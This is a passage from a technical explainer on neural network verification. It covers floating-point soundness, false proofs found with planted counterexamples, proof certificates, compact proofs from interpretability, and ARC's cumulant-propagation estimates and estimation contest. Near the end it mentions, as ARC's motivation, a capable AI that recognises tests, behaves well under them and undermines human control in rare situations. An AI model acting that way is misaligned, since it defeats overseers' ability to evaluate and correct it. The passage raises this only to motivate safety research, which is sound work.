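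When the small network runs in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes y by less than 0.0000003. A real-number proof that y stays below 2.4999 would therefore show that the 32-bit network's output stays below 2.5. If a property holds with almost no margin, having to prove the stricter bound could make the proof fail. The alternative is to fix the order of operations in the deployed software, but *TAO* notes that this takes considerable engineering work and slows the network down.

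### What the leading tools guarantee

PyRAT's developers state that it maintains floating-point soundness. Their 2025 description, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, does not restrict this claim, but the 2026 version, in the report by Ladner and colleagues, limits it to CPUs. PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics card in 2026, so the claim does not cover any proof from that year that relied on the card.

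The 2026 descriptions of alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT contain no claim of floating-point soundness. Alpha-beta-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Using 64 bits makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller, but the total error has no guaranteed limit unless the verifier computes one.

Some "proved" answers are not proofs, even in theory. SobolBox answers "proved" when its sampling and optimisation find no violation, and its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". On the image generators, two of its answers were wrong.

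Rounding also complicates counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly within the limits, and the organisers run the network on a fixed version of the same software. If the output violates the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers cannot use the result to overrule another tool's proof.

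### Planted counterexamples

A false proof usually goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every task in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound. ACT's 200 unconfirmed proofs in 2026 are for the same benchmark.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes such errors easier to catch by providing networks trained to have known counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues trained each network to give a wrong answer at chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else. They discarded any planted counterexample that strong attacks could find, because a verifier would otherwise refute the property before attempting a proof. They also included properties without planted counterexamples, so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

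The benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs:

| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | False proofs on those networks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting neurons | 2 with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 2 with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 1 with tanh, 2 vision transformers | 29 of 30 |
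| Marabou, 2024 version | None | – |
| PyRAT | None | – |

Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its average. The library's code was written for windows that neither overlap nor leave gaps, and it gave wrong bounds without warning for other layouts. The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an external solver.

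Finding no false proofs on this benchmark is weaker evidence about a verifier's soundness than finding one, because a verifier that does not run on a network or runs out of time cannot give a false proof. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not run on the vision transformers. PyRAT also neither proved nor refuted any of the properties with planted counterexamples that it was tested on.

The 2026 competition included a new version of the benchmark with 60 tasks. Alpha-beta-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, proved 14 properties, refuted 45 and received one penalty. NeuralSAT received eight penalties, and Vibecheck and PyRAT received none. Penalties can also result from missing counterexamples, so a penalty does not necessarily mean a false proof. Agate, a new tool, received 955 penalties across the regular track, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples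 invalid.

### Certificates that another program can check

A proof certificate records the argument behind a "proved" answer in enough detail that a much simpler program, called a proof checker, can confirm it. The user then has to trust only the proof checker.

The branch-and-bound proof for the small network shows what a certificate contains. In each of its three final cases, a weighted sum of the input limits proves that y is at most 2.

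| Final case | y is at most | Weights on the input limits |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 0.5 on x1 ≤ 1, 0.5 on −x2 ≤ 1 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 on x1 ≤ 1 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 1 on x1 ≤ 1, 1 on x2 ≤ 1 |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover the whole square, that the upper line used in the first case is valid, and that the sums are correct. It does not need a record of how the verifier chose the splits or found the weights.

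Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) used it to add certificates to Marabou. Each certificate is a tree that matches the verifier's splits, with a list of weights for each final case. It also contains small proofs, called lemmas, of bounds that follow from the ReLU function. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input.

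On the aircraft networks, producing the certificates made verification 5.7% slower on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original verification. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one list of weights grows only linearly with the number of non-zero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions. When the check uses exact fractions, its result does not depend on rounding in the solver that found the weights.

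### The size of a certificate

Certificates can take far more memory than one would expect from this time overhead. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that their size depends heavily on the number of splits. Marabou also stores every lemma it finds during the search, including many that the final proof does not need.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing these lemmas. The method works backwards from the contradiction in each final case and keeps only the lemmas used to derive it. It then looks for lemmas it can remove without losing the contradiction. In the small network, each final case gives a bound of 2, but any bound below 2.5 is enough, so the method could also remove a lemma that improves the bound by less than 0.5.

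The table shows averages before and after minimisation. Size is the number of lists of weights in the certificate.

| Networks | Size | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 → 8 s | 266 → 295 s |
| Control certificates | 163,592 → 51,284 | 14 → 3 s | 87 → 93 s |
| Digit classifier | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 s | 1,278 → 1,583 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | 14.7 → 14.9 s |

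On the digit classifier, checking a certificate originally took longer than verification. Minimisation also prevented memory failures. Without it, Marabou solved 123 of 180 aircraft queries with 16 gigabytes of memory and ran out of memory on the other 57. Removing only the unused lemmas allowed it to solve 151, and it ran out of time on the other 29.

These overheads are relative to Marabou, which is not among the fastest verifiers. In the experiments, Marabou had up to five hours for each aircraft query on one processor. The best tools in the 2026 competition needed less than two minutes, although on more powerful machines.

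Certificates for the largest searches may be impractical. At just 100 bytes per case, a record of the 1.1 billion cases in the drone controller's proof would take 110 gigabytes.

### Who checks the checker

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that checks it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a formally verified replacement, but it does not support some basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks.

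A more detailed certificate allows a simpler checker. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains how this works in propositional logic. From "x or y" and "x or not y", one can conclude x. If the certificate lists only the conclusion, the checker has to search for the statements that imply it. Naming those statements in the certificate removes the search, and the checker can then be small enough to verify.

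*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. It combines Marabou with a logic solver and writes its proofs in a standard format, so that an existing program called Carcara can check them. Carcara is not formally verified, but it uses exact arithmetic and has far less code than PICID. More than 99% of the proofs passed. PICID gave an unsound result on one query, and the proof mechanism identified the steps that could have caused the error. The proofs do not cover the preprocessing that turns the network and property into constraints, so a mistake there could go unnoticed.

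*TorchLean* (2026) addresses that gap by defining the network in the proof assistant Lean and using the same definition to run and verify it. Outside solvers can supply certificates, which Lean checks.

Another approach is to prove part of the verifier correct. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, proved that the partitioning engine of the verifier VeRAPAk, which divides up the input region, always finishes and has a correct structure. Their proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that VeRAPAk uses to analyse each piece.

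A certificate in exact arithmetic proves a property of the network as computed with real numbers. The deployed network rounds its calculations, so even if the checker is perfect, the proof applies to that network only with an allowance for rounding error.

### Judging a claim

Few verifiers can produce certificates, and the competition does not yet require them, although its organisers name this as a long-term goal. Until then, anyone relying on a claim that a network is verified should ask for the following:

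- The exact property, including the network file, the input region and the condition on the output. Until 2026, the competition's format for properties had no precise definition of its syntax, and tools differed in what they accepted.
- The arithmetic that the proof assumes. If it assumes real numbers, the claim should include a rounding allowance that covers the deployed software and hardware.
- The tool's version and settings. Proofs for networks with average pooling may need to be repeated if they used auto_LiRPA before the fix.
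- A counterexample for every refuted property, and a certificate with a named checker for every proved one. If there is no certificate, a second verifier helps only if it is independent. Alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all use auto_LiRPA, so the same bug could mislead all three.
- The number of unsolved cases, counted as unsolved. For alpha-beta-CROWN on the vision transformers, the correct summary is 61.5% proved and 38.5% unknown, even though nobody has found a counterexample.

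## Average behaviour: proofs from explanations and estimates without a guarantee

Most of the properties so far cover every input in a region, so a single bad input makes them false. Sometimes it is enough for the network to be right on most inputs, or for its average output to stay below a limit. These weaker requirements need a distribution, which specifies how likely each input is.

If every point of the square is equally likely, the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) has an average output of only 0.67. The property that y is at most 1.5 is false, because y can reach 2, but it holds on 86% of the square.

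Linear bounds can prove part of this. The bound on the whole square, x1 + 2, is at most 1.5 when x1 ≤ −0.5, so at least 25% of the inputs meet the condition. Halving the square at x1 = 0 gives tighter bounds, which together prove that at least 56% do.

Sampling gets closer with less effort. Running the network on 10,000 random inputs would usually estimate the share to within a percentage point. But the result is not a proof, and sampling reveals little about failures too rare to appear among the samples.

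### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how the length of a proof affects the average accuracy it can guarantee. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and no ReLU layers, and was trained from different random starting weights. On average, the models answer 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly.

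Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. In the simple algorithm here, the head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies what it attends to into the output.

Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the model's weights and a general argument that this number cannot exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of operations the program performs, because a complete proof would have to record them all.

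The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. Its bound equals the true accuracy, but it takes about 2^47 operations. If each input had ten numbers instead of four, there would be 69 billion times as many inputs.

The cubic proof uses the model's structure to check fewer sequences. The order of the numbers hardly matters, except that the model gives its answer at the last position, so the proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input (12, 40, 7, 25), it checks sequences made from 40, 25 and 12, and others made from 40, 25 and 7. The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies, so if the model gets all of these right under the least favourable ordering, it also gets the original input right. At most 64³ combinations remain, and the proof takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than brute force.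 It guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

A sub-cubic proof avoids checking every triple. It separately bounds how strongly the head favours the largest number and how well it copies that number, then assumes the worst cases of both occur together. This takes about 2^21 operations but guarantees only 70.2% accuracy.

| Proof | Operations | Growth with v possible numbers and k positions | Guaranteed accuracy |
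|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | v^(k+1)·k·d | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | v³·k² | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | v²·k² + v²·d | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, one refinement removed | 2^21 | v²·k² + v²·d | 34.9% |

Here d, the width of the model, is 32. The models fail on about 13,000 inputs on average, but the sub-cubic proof leaves about five million unsettled. Almost all of that gap is approximation error.

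The last row shows that the bound doesn't depend only on the number of operations. The refinement separates the average of certain terms from their variation, which doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about as many operations. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and there was some evidence that explanations closer to what the model computes gave tighter bounds.

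### Unexplained noise

No explanation in these experiments was complete. The matrix that determines attention consists mainly of one simple pattern, which gives larger numbers more attention. This pattern can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 7,800, while the rest of the matrix can stretch one by a factor of up to 13.

The remainder looks like noise, but a proof has to assume it takes the values that would most reduce the model's performance. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

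A proof that uses only the remainder's size must allow for a shift of up to 13·√2/√32, or 3.25, in the gap between two attention scores. Moving up one number raises the score by only 1.24, so such a proof cannot rule out that the head attends more to 38 than to 40. If the remainder behaved like a table of random numbers, a typical shift would be about 0.2, which is too small to make the head attend more to 38.

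The measured bounds fell accordingly. One proof that simplified the attention matrix guaranteed 67.5% accuracy, but only 28.4% when it bounded the remainder by size alone. For the path that bypasses attention, the same change reduced the guarantee from 63.3% to 0.0003%, which is true but useless because random guessing would get 1.6%.

Noise is even more damaging when several noisy parts follow one another. Consider linear layers of 256 neurons whose weights are 1/16 or −1/16, with random signs. If the errors in the incoming values are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and a typical error stays the same size from layer to layer. In the worst case, all 256 errors line up with the signs of the weights, and the error grows by a factor of 16. A bound that allows for this at every layer grows by a factor of 65,536 over four layers. Measuring errors by straight-line distance reduces the worst-case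 factor to about 2 per layer, but the bound still grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Gross and colleagues identify these compounding structureless errors as a key obstacle to compact proofs. Small errors in a trained model may well cancel, but we can use this in a proof only if we show why they cancel.

Later work extended compact proofs to other networks. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Its proof ran about three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar approach to a layer of ReLUs. All of these networks are tiny and perform tasks with an exact mathematical description.

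### Carrying a distribution through the network

Another response to noise is to stop assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, has developed a method called cumulant propagation. The method in effect assumes that the interactions it leaves out are small or average out, so it produces an estimate rather than a bound.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to ReLU networks with random weights, as they are before training. The inputs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average of each output for one particular network from its weights, without running it on any input.

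Cumulant propagation works through the layers like bound propagation, but it carries an approximate distribution instead of a set of possible values. Cumulants describe this distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. Each layer takes three steps:

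1. Apply the weights W. The means μ become Wμ, and the covariance matrix C becomes WCWᵀ. Third-order cumulants need three copies of W. This step adds no error.
2. Apply the ReLU. If a neuron's input is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output is μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability below a given value. Series of further terms give the covariances and the corrections for higher cumulants.
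3. Keep the cumulants up to a chosen order K, drop the rest, and continue with the next layer.

Suppose the small network's inputs are standard normal. These inputs are unbounded, so y has no finite upper bound, but its mean and variance are easy to compute exactly. The two ReLU inputs are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 2. Each ReLU output therefore has mean 0.564, and y has mean 1.128 and variance 1.363, rounded to three decimals.

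An error appears when a later step needs the whole distribution of y and the method has kept only part of it. For example, we can use the stored cumulants to estimate how often y exceeds a threshold:

| Event | True probability | Estimate from mean and variance | Estimate with the third cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| y > 2.5 | 13.3% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| y > 5 | 0.64% | 0.05% | 0.36% |

A normal distribution is symmetric, but y is never negative and has a long upper tail. The third cumulant captures some of this asymmetry. Including it raises the estimate for the rarer event from 1/14 of the true value to only a little over half.

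The method works better on wide networks because each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related terms, and such sums are close to normally distributed. In a network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so terms that contain its higher powers shrink quickly as n grows. Variances do not shrink like this, so the method has to handle terms more precisely when the same neuron appears in them more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this extra precision and a related correction, the error no longer fell as width increased.

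Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each to reach an error of about ε, so its running time grows as n²/ε². The basic version of cumulant propagation matches this rate. Storing the high-order cumulants in factorised form reduces the running time to order n/ε². The theorem requires a fixed depth and an ε² no larger than about 1/n². It also assumes polynomial activation functions, so the evidence for ReLUs comes from experiments.

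### Shallow networks and rare events

Wu and colleagues compared the methods at width 256, giving each the same number of operations. With two hidden layers, the factorised versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the estimates became worse than sampling once K reached 4. They conjecture that, for L hidden layers of width n, the error relative to the output's variance is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, so a deeper network would need more width for the same accuracy.

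The comparison counts operations rather than running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the programs often take longer than sampling to reach the same accuracy, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise them for real hardware.

Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so that the average output became a probability. With K = 3, the calculation took about as many operations as 5,695 samples. That many samples would have only a 1% chance of including an event with a probability of 1 in 570,000. Cumulant propagation estimated such probabilities with a typical error of less than 30%. It still beat every other method tested at probabilities down to about 1 in 50 million, although its estimates there were much less accurate.

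### Depth 32 and the White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC knew that its method broke down in deep networks, and in 2026 it set up a public contest to find a better one. It ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of random networks and estimates the average value of every neuron in the last layer. The score, where lower is better, is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, with a minimum share of 10% in the main phases.

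The rules allowed any method, including sampling. In its announcement, ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget that allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network. The best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

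One of the participants' write-ups, *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), attributes the problem to errors in the means. An error in a neuron's average input changes its average output by about the same amount (an amplification of 1 in the error recursion), so errors do not fade, and each layer adds more. The write-up reports that ARC's algorithm with K = 3 had a mean squared error of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ at 4 layers and 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 32, about 300 times as much.

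Correcting the final estimate helped only a little. *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator* reports that multiplying all the outputs by one constant reduced the error about threefold. The more elaborate corrections did no better. The predictable part of the remaining error shrank exponentially with depth, and by the last layer it was indistinguishable from zero.

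Several teams tried to adapt propagation to this depth. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* describes a version calibrated on other random networks. Team Puffi changed how the method compresses the distribution after each layer (*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*). Pepper trained a network to propagate the cumulants (*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, 2026).

The sampling entries did better by choosing their inputs well or correcting for unrepresentative ones. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed set spread evenly in all directions. The moment-propagation write-up combined sampling with cumulant estimates. Its program runs about 6,000 samples and compares their average at layer 6 with the cumulant estimate, which is still accurate there. The difference indicates how unrepresentative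 the samples are, and the program uses it to correct their average at layer 32.

The table gives public leaderboard scores in units of 10⁻⁷. Some come from the participants' own write-ups and others from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the entries.

| Entry | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper | Learned propagation | 19.5 |
| *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* | Calibrated propagation | 17.7 |
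| Team Puffi, first entry | Modified cumulant propagation | 16.5 |
| Organisers' reference | Plain sampling | 6.5 |
| *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, second entry | Sampling | 3.1 |
| *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* | Sampling corrected by propagation | 2.9 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread inputs | 1.6 |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Evenly spread inputs corrected by propagation | 0.9 |

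All three entries that avoided sampling did worse than plain sampling. But propagation was still useful as a correction, which is how the best entry in the table uses it.

The best remaining entry on the public leaderboard scored 0.18, and its method was unpublished when jamesrahenry wrote the survey. Two entries with far better scores had disappeared after a final re-scoring. The survey also cites an experiment in which a participant supplied the true means and covariances at every layer. This would have scored 0.55, which is worse than 0.18, so better estimates of those two statistics could not have won the phase.

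In a separate test, jamesrahenry gave sampling and a simple propagation method the same amount of compute, and found that the depth at which sampling became more accurate increased with width. That depth was less than 24 layers at width 64 and at least 48 layers at width 1,024. At width 256 and depth 32, the two methods were about equally accurate. Sampling used only about 512 runs at width 256, far fewer than the contest allowed. More runs keep improving a sample average, but more compute does not improve a propagation method unless it tracks more cumulants.

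For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant propagation more competitive. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, an entrant ranked about tenth at the time, writes that the change had a large effect. 504aldo's entry used no samples and scored about 200 times better than pure sampling.

Most of this gain came from the higher cumulants. ARC's example program, which tracks only means and covariances, had a mean squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding third-order cumulants reduced the error to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and adding an approximation of the fourth-order ones halved that.

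The third-order cumulants of 1,024 neurons would fill a table of about a billion numbers. Even ARC's factorised algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted compute budget. The entry stores each layer's contribution to the table separately and compresses the older contributions, which helped reduce the computation to 37% of the budget. Faster matrix multiplication and related engineering then reduced it to 25%. Keeping only the four most recent contributions, instead of compressing the older ones, made the error almost 50 times larger, so departures from normality that arise in early layers still affect the last one.

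Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. The final rankings depend on new networks that entrants have not seen, and as of early December 2026 the rankings do not appear to be public for either phase. The leaderboard scores are therefore provisional, and most explanations of them come only from the participants.

### Giving up the guarantee

Unlike a sound bound, a cumulant estimate can be wrong in either direction, and the calculation does not show by how much. In the small network, an estimate of 0.05% for a true probability of 0.64% could lead someone to accept a system that fails 14 times as often as expected. The theorem by Wu and colleagues bounds the average error over random weights, so it does not guarantee the estimate for any particular network, even a random one.

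Sampling offers more assurance in this respect. If 5,695 independent random inputs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. This bound holds for any network, trained or not, as long as the inputs come from the distribution of interest.

ARC accepts the loss because it wants to answer questions that sampling may never settle. Its example is whether a highly intelligent AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Such a system might recognise a test and behave well, so running it on many inputs could be misleading. Nobody can yet prove such a property of a large model either. An estimate computed from the weights does not require anyone to find the dangerous input.

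The same estimates could also guide training. Ordinary training cannot correct a disastrous behaviour that never occurs in the training examples. Cumulant estimates have derivatives with respect to the weights, so a training program could directly reduce the estimated probability of that behaviour. Wu and colleagues tested the basic idea by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

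They also make what they call a bold conjecture, that a method which reasons from the weights can match any estimation procedure if it has a record of how training produced those weights. If this is true, one could, for example, estimate without playing any games how often one chess-playing network beats another.

Trained networks are the main difficulty. In a random network, there is little reason for the terms that the method drops to reinforce one another. Training changes the weights together to produce particular behaviour, so the dropped terms may be the ones that matter. ARC expects specific high-order cumulants to become important in trained networks and expects the algorithm to need extra information about which ones to track. Updating this information after every training step could keep the estimates accurate, but ARC does not yet have an algorithm that does this.

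Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part. Compact proofs can already use structure in small trained networks, but they lose most of their precision on the noise. Cumulant propagation handles random weights well but cannot find the structure. A method for trained networks would probably need to use the structure and also handle the randomness.

Wu and colleagues note that Fischer and others used means and covariances to train small digit classifiers in 2022, but the new theorems do not cover those networks. The current method also needs a formula for the input distribution, which nobody has for photographs or text. ARC says it is difficult to design estimators that perform well on even tiny trained networks.
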